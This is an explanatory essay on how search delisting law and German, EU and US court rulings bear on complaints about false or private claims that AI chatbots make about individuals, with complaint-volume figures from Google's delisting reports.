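# What search delisting requests teach about handling AI model outputs on private individuals

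## How search delisting works and how a model's answer differs from a search result

Search delisting removes a link from the results a search engine shows for a person's name, but the page itself stays online. People in Europe have had a right to ask for this since May 2014, when the European Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain and Google* on a complaint about two old newspaper notices. By February 2025, Google alone had received about 1.7 million requests covering 6.8 million web addresses, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Each request requires a private company to weigh a person's privacy and reputation against the public's interest in knowing something.

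People now ask generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, many of the questions they used to put to a search engine, including who somebody is. Some of the answers are wrong, and others are true but badly out of date, or include details the person would rather keep private. That person, or someone acting on their behalf, then asks the company that runs the model to change the answer. Here, "requester" means whoever makes the request, and "operator" means the company, whether it runs a search engine or a model. Many requesters are private individuals, meaning people with no role in public life that would give the public a claim to information about them. How much of the practice developed for search an operator can reuse for them depends on what delisting is and how a model produces its answers.

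### The Google Spain case

In January and March 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a daily newspaper widely read in Catalonia, printed two notices of a real-estate auction to recover social security debts. The notices named one of the debtors, Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put the pages online. According to the case summary in inimoigustegiid.ee's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, Costeja asked the newspaper in 2009 to take them down because he had settled the matter years before. The newspaper refused, and he turned to Google, where a search for his name brought up both pages.

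In March 2010 he complained about the newspaper and Google to the Spanish data protection authority. The authority rejected the complaint against *La Vanguardia* because the newspaper had a legal reason to print the notices. A ministry had ordered them to attract as many bidders as possible. The authority upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged the decision in Spain's National High Court, which referred the questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice.

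The European Court of Justice rejected Google's two main arguments. The first was that a search engine handles everything on the web without picking out personal data, and has no knowledge of or control over what the pages contain. The Court held that a search company is a controller because it decides why and how its engine collects, indexes and displays information. In European data protection law, a controller is whoever makes those decisions and is therefore responsible for them. Google's second argument was that a person who wants information removed should go to the publisher, who put it there and can judge whether it is lawful. The Court reasoned that the listing can intrude on private life more than the page itself, because a search on a name gives any user "a structured overview" of what the web holds about a person. The user can then build a profile from pieces that would otherwise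 have been very hard to connect. The Court also noted that copies spread easily from site to site and that some publishers are beyond the reach of EU law.

To many people's surprise, the Court held that even accurate, lawfully published data can become "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" over time, and that a person can then have the link removed without proving that it does any harm. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through a name search, unless there is a particular reason for the public to have that access, such as the person's role in public life. Most of the later disputes are about how to apply this balancing test. Because the information about Costeja was sensitive and had been published sixteen years earlier, the Court found that he could require Google to remove the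 two links, unless the Spanish court saw some special public interest in keeping them.

### What delisting changes and what it leaves alone

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, describes the limits of delisting in *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). After a delisting, the page no longer appears when someone searches for the person's name. It remains on the publisher's site and in the search engine's index and cache, and other search terms still lead to it, so a historian looking for auction notices in Catalonia in 1998 could find Costeja's. Full erasure from the index is exceptional; the guidelines give the example of a search engine that stopped following a publisher's instructions not to index a page.

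Google takes the same approach. It delists a page only for queries that relate to the person's name, after a manual review, and emails its decision to the requester. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet for search companies, adds that the company generally does not need to tell the website about a delisting. In one typical case it describes, a former employee still appears in a firm's online directory ten years after leaving, and the search engine should delist the page. In another, a senior official wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal in their own office, and the search engine may refuse.

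Delisting leaves the information available to anyone who knows how to look, but this narrowness lets a regulator protect Costeja from a curious landlord or employer without touching a newspaper's archive. It also makes a wrong decision less harmful than a wrong deletion would be. Delisting is possible because of how search engines work. Staufer (2025) explains in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a search engine uses an index to map terms to documents outside it, so an operator can remove an unwanted result by changing the relevant entries.

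### The rights a requester can use

The Court decided Google Spain under a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has since replaced it. Four of the GDPR's provisions are relevant here.

The accuracy principle (Article 5) requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are not. The right to rectification (Article 16) lets a person have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. The right to erasure (Article 17) lets a person have data deleted on any of six grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. It has five exceptions, of which freedom of expression and information comes up most often.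 The right to object (Article 21) lets a person oppose the use of their data for reasons related to their particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB notes that this reverses the older rule, which required the person to show compelling grounds.

Delisting requests rely on the rights to erasure and objection. The right to rectification has mattered less in search, because a search company cannot correct an article someone else published. It matters much more with a model, because the system produces the text itself. EU legislators are negotiating amendments to the GDPR. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so the basis for these rights will probably not change much, though the final text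 is still open.

### How a model produces a claim about a person

A chatbot can produce a statement about someone in two ways, and an operator that receives a complaint needs to know which one applies.

When a model answers from memory, it relies only on its parameters, which are billions of numerical values set during training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts these values so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The trained model has no stored documents to look things up in. When a user asks about a person, it generates a reply piece by piece, favouring continuations that are probable given the text so far. If the training text repeated a fact about the person often enough, the probable continuation will usually be the true one.

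Staufer measured how much models memorise about individuals, using 200 people and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. The test takes a sentence such as "Jane's profession is biologist", swaps in other professions, and compares how probable the model makes each version. Some values are probable for almost anyone, so Staufer measures how much the person's name raises the probability compared with a generic subject like "This person", then subtracts a weighted share of the rise that similar names produce. If the true value ranks first after these adjustments, Staufer counts the model as having learned the fact. Memorisation increased with model size and with the person's presence on the web.

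A model has probably learned fewer true facts about a private individual, such as a shopkeeper, than about a minister, so it has less to reveal. It also has less to base an answer on, and Staufer notes that models may invent attributes when the prompt gives them little to distinguish one person from another. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of researcher Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. Newer models may well answer correctly. The paper's more general argument is less likely to become outdated, because it shows that the usual training objectives lead to some errors even when the training data contain none. For the purpose of complaints, a fabricated claim is a statement about a real person that the model produced and no source supports.

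To produce an answer from retrieval, the system searches for pages at the time of the question and passes their text to the model, which composes a reply from them, often with links. A person needs much less web presence to appear in this kind of answer, since one page may be enough. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested how well models and agents (models that can take several steps on their own, such as running searches) can profile someone from a full name and a main affiliation. Its subjects were 30 consenting researchers, chosen because academics leave a lot of reliable public data. This makes the test close to a worst case, and people with a thinner record would be harder to profile. The test is still very close to what worried the judges in 2014. They feared that a user could put together a profile from a list of results, and an agent does this for the user.

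Retrieval reduces invention, but a typical mistake with it is namesake confusion, where the reply attributes to one person facts about another with the same or a similar name. A careful reader can tell the two people apart in a list of results, where they appear on separate lines, but a paragraph merges them into one person. A model may also combine retrieval with memory, for example by fetching three pages and filling a gap between them from memory, and the user can't see which parts were retrieved.

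### Four differences from a search result

The wording is the system's own. A search result shows a title and a few words from a page that someone else wrote, and the user can open the page and see that it is, say, an official notice from 1998. A model's paragraph may drop the date and the setting and leave only that the man had debts. Readers may not make allowance for this. In 2024 an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded that users are likely to take its outputs about individuals as accurate whether or not they are, as Hummel (2024), in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*, reported for Reuters. (Whether its own wording also makes the operator legally liable as an author is a separate question.)

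A model's answer may also come without a source. Every search result points to a page that a reviewer can open, date and judge. An answer from retrieval often does too, though the page may not support what the model wrote. An answer from the model's memory points to no page, and *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, states that there was no straightforward and computationally feasible way to trace generated text back to particular training documents. Somebody therefore has to find out independently whether the answer is true.

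A chatbot usually picks among probable continuations with some randomness, so the same question can produce an accusation one day and a refusal the next. Search results change too, but a reviewer can check whether a given link appears in the results for a name. Staufer also cites work in which small changes of style, or a translation, altered what a model revealed. A requester's screenshot may therefore be genuine but impossible to reproduce, and one clean answer after a fix is only weak evidence that the fix worked.

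Finally, a delisting form asks for web addresses, so the operator knows exactly what the complaint is about and what to act on. In a model, a fact about a person has no single address. Staufer describes it as an association spread across the parameters, and the operator would first have to establish which associations are there. Deleting them is harder still. Retraining the model without the data is very expensive; *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the energy costs of training alone at up to several million dollars. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information, without retraining it from scratch, but the same paper considered it far from ready for use. An operator can more easily add an output filter, which works outside the model and blocks or changes an answer before the user sees it.

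An April 2024 complaint from noyb, a European privacy advocacy group, shows how these problems combine, though it gives only the complainant's side. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a public figure who found that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for him and asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. Noyb says OpenAI also did not tell him what data it held about him or where the data came from. A search engine could easily have delisted the page with the wrong date and left the other results in place.

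Regulators disagree about whether a model contains any personal data to erase. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes the Hamburg data protection commissioner's argument that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to particular people. If that is right, a person's rights may apply to the training data but not to the model. The EDPB is more cautious. According to Staufer's summary, it holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that the controller has to assess whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means. The dispute matters little to someone falsely said to have a conviction, because the harm comes from the model's answer, and an operator can act on that whichever regulator is right.

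### A shop owner with three complaints

An invented case illustrates these differences. A customer asks a chatbot about a woman who runs a small bicycle shop in a European town, then shows her the reply. It includes her real bankruptcy from fifteen years ago, her home address, and a fraud conviction that never happened. She asks the chatbot's operator to remove all three.

The bankruptcy closely resembles Costeja's case. A local newspaper reported it at the time, the article is still online, and the chatbot found it there. A search engine could delist the article for her name. The chatbot's operator could similarly keep the page out of answers to questions about her, but delisting applies only to searches for her name. If another user asks which shops in the town have gone bankrupt, the system may search without her name, find the same article, and name her in its answer. Excluding the page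 also doesn't help if the model learned the story in training.

Her address is also accurate, so rectification can't help her, and she would have to rely on erasure or objection. It comes from an old business directory from the years when she ran the shop out of her home. Hardly anyone would have noticed it on page nine of the search results, but the chatbot has put it in the same paragraph as her name, her shop and her past debts.

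No web page reports the conviction that the chatbot attributes to her. The model may have taken it from a namesake in another city, or produced it only because "bankruptcy" and "fraud" often occur together in the training text. Search delisting has no procedure for such a claim, because there is no link to remove and no publisher to approach. The accuracy principle and the right to rectification fit it best, but the operator must first establish that the claim is false, and she cannot easily produce a document showing that no court ever convicted her. The conviction may also fail to appear when the operator's staff ask the chatbot the customer's question.

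## Deciding whether the operator is an intermediary or an author

The shop owner can ask only the company that runs the chatbot to remove the invented fraud conviction. The company's duties to her depend on whether a generated sentence counts as information it passes on from others, as a search result does, or as its own statement. Several German courts have ruled on this question since September 2025, but they do not yet agree. Most of the cases concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results.

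### Two kinds of duty

A search company normally has to act only after somebody tells it about a problem. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *KI Flash* (2026) that under this rule, known as notice and takedown, an operator becomes liable for other people's content once it knows of a violation and fails to remove or block it. Anyone who publishes their own statement is liable for it from the start.

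Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* describes the German version of this distinction. A direct "interferer" causes harm through its own conduct, while an indirect one contributes to harm that somebody else causes. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search companies as indirect interferers. It reasoned that people cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages would threaten the search engines' existence. Search companies also usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so they have no good way to check whether the content is true. A search company therefore had to act only when a specific notice made it aware of a violation that was obvious at first glance.

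Few complaints about reputation meet that standard. If a blogger calls a builder a cheat and the builder denies it, the search company cannot tell from the complaint who is right. The builder can still sue the blogger, but the shop owner has no blogger to sue. The same problem became important in Munich.

### The Munich case

The Munich Regional Court I issued LG München I (2026) on 28 May 2026 under docket number 26 O 869/26. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries, which mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When a user typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

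On 20 January 2026, a search with that suggestion produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the company lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, kept demanding money after they had paid, and often changed its name and web addresses so that people could not trace it. The overview ended with advice on what readers should do. A search six days later produced a similar overview, which also accused the company of billing people based on phone calls that never took place.

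Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about a different business. The article did not mention the publishers, but the system applied its claims to them, much like confusing two people who share a name.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter, with a copy by email, demanding that it stop showing the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the text came back. Google replied by email that day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that address and referring the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February the search still produced an overview similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

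By the time the court ruled, the same search produced different overviews, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The system could evidently distinguish between the two. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, so it is unclear whether the complaint contributed to it.

### Google's defences

Google mainly argued that it had acted only as a search engine. It said that the overview automatically displayed other people's information, that users could see this from the links, and that Google had not adopted the information as its own. It concluded that it was at most an indirect interferer and had to act only on an obvious violation.

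In Google's view, the complaint did not show one. It said it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the companies the overview linked them to, and that the lawyers had not explained why the other statements were false. This is a reasonable description of a reviewer's position, since someone reading such a complaint for the first time knows nothing about who owns a German publishing house.

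Google also tried to show that the overview had some basis by submitting customer reviews and forum posts that complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders, poor service and changing names. Finally, it argued that the text had disappeared, so there was no longer any danger of repetition or urgency.

The court held, uncontroversially, that the claimants could not use the GDPR's right to erasure because they were companies and the GDPR protects only natural persons. It also found that the EU's AI Act only allowed them to complain to a market surveillance authority. It decided the case under the German law of personality rights, which protects a company's business reputation as well as a person's reputation. The court relied on the same line of cases for companies and individuals, so its reasoning about authorship should apply to a private individual, who could also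 use the GDPR.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own content

The court had to decide whether a reasonable average user would see Google as having visibly taken responsibility for the content. Under the Federal Court's case law, judges should be cautious about finding this. The Munich judges found it anyway, partly because of how the overview was written. It affirmed the user's query, summarised the results in its own words, and arranged them under headings about the features of the scam and what to do about it, a structure that none of the linked pages had. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

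The court gave more weight to the fact that the overview contained claims found on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of switching names back and forth. An ordinary list of results would probably not have included the law firm's article, because the article was about someone else.

The judges then found that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply here. People need links to navigate the web, but they do not need an overview as well. Google could check the text without contacting an outside author, by comparing the overview with the pages the system had used, but it had not done so even after the complaints. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious ones would have no remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims.

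Google had also relied on a 2013 autocomplete ruling, in which the Federal Court held search companies responsible for their suggestions in principle, but generally only after they had received a notice. The Munich court considered a suggested search term, which amounts to a question, fundamentally different from an overview, which gives an answer.

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied with a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page. If a headline makes sense by itself, the publisher is liable for it even when the article inside corrects the impression. The court thought an overview works the same way, since it makes a complete statement with no hint that it may be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

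This last argument is stronger against Google's product than against some others. A chatbot that shows a clear warning next to its answer, or says that it found nothing reliable about a person, gives the reader a reason to check. The court did not rule on how prominent a warning would have to be, but a general notice at the bottom of the screen probably would not have helped.

### What the court left open and what it refused

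The judges did not need to decide whether an operator has to check its system's statements before anyone complains, because the publishers had sent notice twice. They thought a court might reasonably require a notice first, but they rejected the further condition that the violation must be obvious. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary from a law firm, suggests that this rejection may affect search companies more than the question of authorship does.

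That seems right for everyday complaints. If other courts follow the Munich court, a reviewer can no longer close a complaint about an overview just because the error is not obvious at first glance. The reviewer has to open the linked pages and check whether they support the text. This works when the answer was based on retrieved pages, but an answer generated from the model's memory has no pages to compare it with. The Munich court did not have to consider such an answer, but the lack of a source seems unlikely to put the operator in a better position.

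The publishers lost on some points. The overview had connected them with a debt collection firm, and the court let this stand because the claim did little damage to their reputation and they had not shown that it was false. Google had to show that the seriously damaging factual claims were true. The court also refused to prohibit the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious manner, because neither overview contained it. Readers might infer it, but an operator is not liable for everything a reader could infer.

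The court classified the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects opinions even when they are harsh or unreasonable. This one lost its protection mainly because it relied on a false factual claim, the supposed link to the other companies. But the judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the sentence and no person held the view. They regarded the overview primarily as a commercial service. An operator that defends a harsh model-generated opinion about somebody as free speech may therefore have a weaker case in Germany than a newspaper columnist would.

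Under the order, Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, and the court declined to limit the order to Germany. The text had already disappeared, but that was not enough to avoid the order because Google had not signed an undertaking and nobody could rule out that the system would produce the statements again.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Google considers the ruling wrong and maintains that most overviews are accurate, though it accepts that some miss context or misread the web. There seems to be no appeal ruling yet. Because the publishers applied for an interim injunction, these proceedings cannot go beyond the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Federal Court of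 Justice could rule on the issue only if there were a full trial on the same facts or a different case reached it.

### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm

Three other German courts had already considered whether a company is liable for what its AI system produces. Vetrugno sees them as converging on one principle, and they did reach similar views, but in very different disputes.

The Frankfurt Regional Court ruled on 10 September 2025 on a complaint that a group of doctors brought under competition law about an AI Overview on penis enlargement surgery, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* quotes the court as accepting that an objectively incorrect overview could unreasonably obstruct competitors, particularly where it concerns medical information. The doctors lost because the court found that the overview was not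 false. The ruling is of limited use to a private individual, who does not usually compete with Google or depend on it for customers.

In LG Hamburg (2025), Campact, a German campaigning association, challenged a statement made on the social network X by the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Replying to a user's prompt, the account had listed organisations that supposedly depended on state funding and stated that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any federal money. In an order of 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited the statement and held that the company running the account, which heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies as xAI, had adopted the statement by presenting it there.

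The court saw no reason to think users would discount the post because an AI wrote it. If anything, they would trust it more, since Grok itself described its statements as based on facts. The order is only a few paragraphs long, however, and the company had submitted no evidence on whether the claim was true. The reply also appeared publicly under Grok's own account name, which looks more like publishing than an answer in a private chat does.

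The judges in the Hamm case had more facts to consider. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a company offering cosmetic treatments, whose website had a chatbot for patients. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had any specialist qualification, and the chatbot's later answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

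The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. It also stated that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only the company's own website texts, which contained no such claim. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected both arguments. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the chatbot and a filter on the German word for a specialist doctor. The court took this as proof that the company had enough control over the system, and treated the chatbot as a tool the company used to communicate with patients.

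The judges also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. They knew of no evidence for it and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's. The company would be unlikely to have put a chatbot on its website if it expected patients to distrust the chatbot's answers.

This case concerned misleading advertising, and the false claims flattered the people they described. Still, it shows that a business that deploys a chatbot can be liable, and not only the company that trained the model. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026. The case may therefore give the higher court its first chance to rule on the issue, though under unfair competition law.

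### The Berlin ruling and the case for operators

Four days after the Munich judgment, another court accepted much of what Google had argued in Munich. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat. When users asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, the systems named cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The distributor argued that Google was using its trade marks.

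The Berlin judges disagreed. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that Google has only created a new format for search results and does not expect it to write its own content. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text. The judges also found that Google did not decisively influence what an answer contained, because this depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query.

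SKW Schwarz argues that the two rulings are compatible. Both courts considered whether the output looked like a search format or an independent statement, but the facts differed. The Berlin texts largely kept to the content of the linked pages, while the Munich overview added false accusations. The legal tests also differed, since a company uses a trade mark only if the mark appears in its own commercial communication.

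This explains the different outcomes, but the courts still disagree about two facts that will come up in almost every case. The Munich judges thought users take an overview as a finished answer, while the Berlin judges thought users see a summary of other people's pages. The courts also disagreed about what kind of control matters. Google decides how the system works but does not choose any particular sentence. The Munich and Hamm judges considered control over the system sufficient, while the Berlin judges looked for influence over the content.

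Grünecker makes the broader case for the Berlin view. Search engines have always selected, ranked and presented information automatically, and it is not obvious that doing so in full sentences should make an operator an author. The systems generate each answer afresh from a user's question and outside sources, so no employee can approve it in advance. If every answer counts as the operator's own statement, operators may restrict answers too much. Grünecker also points to a non-binding EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which focuses on managing risks and does not treat providers as having authored everything their models generate.

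Some evidence supports the worry about restriction. According to noyb, OpenAI's only remedy in the date-of-birth case would have blocked everything about the man. An operator facing a fine for each false sentence could do the same for thousands of people by refusing to answer questions about anyone who complains. Somebody who wants to know whether a builder has a licence would then get no answer, and would probably never find out why. The Munich court rejected this kind of argument only because Google had not supported its claim that liability would make AI in search impossible. Another court might take a different view if it had better evidence.

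Reliance on web sources is a better defence for some answers than for others. If a chatbot accurately reports the shop owner's bankruptcy, gives the date and links to the newspaper article, the operator has done something close to what a search engine does. The fraud conviction comes from no source, so the operator has no third party to point to. It makes sense to assess each sentence separately, even when both claims appear in one answer. Even an accurate summary carries some risk. SKW Schwarz reads the Munich judgment to mean that a sufficiently independent treatment of real sources can also count as the operator's own statement.

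Operators also have a good argument that they cannot predict every question. The Hamm court found that the cosmetic company should have foreseen a question about its doctors' qualifications and prevented the wrong answer before launch. But a general-purpose chatbot may receive questions about any of several hundred million Europeans, and its operator cannot prepare for each of them. For private individuals, the fairest compromise seems to be a duty that begins when someone complains and applies even if the error is not obvious. This is also close to what the Munich court required in practice.

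### The data protection route

A private individual in Europe can avoid much of this dispute by relying on the GDPR. Since Google Spain, a search company has been a controller even though others write the pages it links to, so a person can bring a claim without proving that the company is the author. In July 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also dropped the requirement of an obvious violation for delisting claims under the GDPR, because a search company has to weigh both sides' rights equally from the start.

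The route has been slow for people complaining about chatbots. noyb filed the complaint about the date of birth with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024. It asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, order the company to answer the man's request for his data, and fine it. According to noyb, OpenAI said that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in September 2024, after OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary the provider of ChatGPT in Europe. The Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025.

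That month noyb filed another complaint, this time in Norway and on behalf of a private individual. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. A neighbour who recognised those details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

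OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding online search. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but argued that the false information could remain in the model. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision yet.

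A wrong birthday does little harm and is easy to disprove, so that case tests whether an operator can correct a simple fact at all. Holmen's case is much more serious, but the output may be impossible to reproduce by the time a regulator looks at it. In an injunction case, the Munich court treated the risk of recurrence as a reason to act. A data protection authority also has to decide exactly what it is ordering the company to erase.

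### Whether the model itself contains personal data

In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that a model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and in the authority's view a token or number by itself has no link to a particular person. The authority acknowledges that researchers can sometimes extract training data, but thinks this takes too much effort for the model as a whole to count as personal data.

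On this view, a company could lawfully use a model that somebody had trained unlawfully, although the training would still be a violation. But the authority accepted that people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs.

The EDPB set out its more cautious test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it about the people in its training set, and very unlikely that users could obtain such data through their questions, even unintentionally. Both judgments must take into account all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use. National authorities have to assess each model individually, and a company that claims anonymity needs documents to support the claim.

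The Board also considered models that a company trained unlawfully on personal data. If the model still contains personal data, the violation may affect whether the company can lawfully use it, and another company that deploys the model should check how the developer made it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, but it does apply to any personal data the system processes in use.

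The Hamburg authority and the Board disagree about what counts as storing a fact. The Hamburg authority looked at the model's individual numbers, which mean nothing in isolation, while the Board looked at what people can get out of the whole model. The Board's approach seems more convincing for facts that a model reliably reproduces, because a person's privacy does not depend on the format in which a company keeps the information. The Hamburg view is more plausible for a fabricated claim such as Holmen's conviction, because the model may have no stored record of a conviction, only a tendency to continue certain sentences in a certain way.

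The difference matters when a requester wants more than to have an answer blocked. On the Board's view, she may be able to demand a change to the model if it contains her data, whereas on the Hamburg view she could ask only for changes to the system's output.

### Defamation in the United States

American claimants usually seek damages for defamation and must show some degree of fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In most states, a private individual needs to prove only negligence. German claimants can get an injunction without proving fault.

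In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host. In 2023 the editor of a website about firearms asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false account in which Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, was accused of embezzlement. The editor had seen warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, found out within about an hour and a half that the account was false, and never published it.

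The court granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025 for several independent reasons. No reasonable reader in the editor's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and what the editor already knew. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he needed to prove as a public figure. He had also suffered no harm and had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The ruling is the best support in these cases for the defence that operators warn their users, but the facts were unusually favourable to the operator. The only known reader was a journalist who distrusted the answer and had the means to check it. The shop owner's customer did not distrust the answer and had no means to check it, and the shop owner may have lost business as a result. The court also refused to find negligence simply because a model had made an error, which will probably help operators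 more widely.

Starbuck v. Google has gone further. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Because a judge takes the claimant's allegations as given at this stage, the ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

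Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. Before any exchange of evidence, the judge would not rule out that the system could understand its own programming. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence, because a model that generates false accusations of crimes can just as easily generate a false account of how it was developed. Google's internal records would be much more informative, and the lawsuit may now reveal some of them.

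For a private individual, the most useful lesson from Walters may be the importance of complaining, which he never did. An operator can plausibly say that it did not foresee one false sentence among billions, but this is much harder to say after the person has reported the sentence, explained why it is false, and then found the system repeating it to somebody else.

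## Planning for the volume of requests

If an operator's duty begins when somebody complains, the operator needs enough people to read the complaints. Search companies have published figures on this work for years. Chatbot companies have published very little, so anyone planning a chatbot complaints team has to start from the search figures and work out what would differ.

### How many requests search companies receive

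By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 delisting requests covering 6,809,234 URLs (web addresses). More than 27,000 of the requests arrived in the week it opened its form in May 2014. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of the first five years from inside the company, reports that people asked Google to delist about 282,000 URLs in the first two months and an average of about 47,000 a month from January 2015 onwards. A company staffed for the later rate would have received six months of work in the first two months.

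A surge was probably unavoidable, because the ruling was news across Europe and people had years of old pages to complain about. Volumes then settled, and later rose again. Google's weekly figures add up to these totals:

| 52 weeks to February | Requests | URLs | URLs per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 119,000 | 551,000 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | 167,000 | 601,000 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 178,000 | 694,000 | 3.9 |
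| 2023 | 146,000 | 553,000 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 162,000 | 615,000 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 178,000 | 816,000 | 4.6 |

Requests and URLs both grew by about half from 2020 to 2025, with a clear dip in between. Google received almost the same number of requests in the years ending February 2022 and February 2025, but those in the later year covered about 122,000 more URLs. Reviewers decide on each URL separately, so an operator that forecast only the number of requests would have hired too few reviewers.

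A single website can cause a noticeable part of the growth. Google has now received requests for 77,213 URLs on mrkoll.se, a Swedish people-search site, and has delisted more pages from it than from any other domain. The site was not among the twenty most requested in Bertram and colleagues' count, which ran to May 2019. Requests about directory sites, by contrast, fell steeply when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and 80% of the directories that people had complained about before received no further requests. When the researchers checked 500 of the largest of these, only 54.6% were still online.

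Google's figures understate how many requests arrive through its form. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* explains that the company has excluded spam requests, some of them from automated systems, since July 2017. Google also lowered its totals by 4,056 requests and 65,063 URLs in December 2019 after finding an error.

Growth seems to have continued since February 2025, at least in Poland. Requests from Poles rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), which relies on a newspaper's account of Google's figures.

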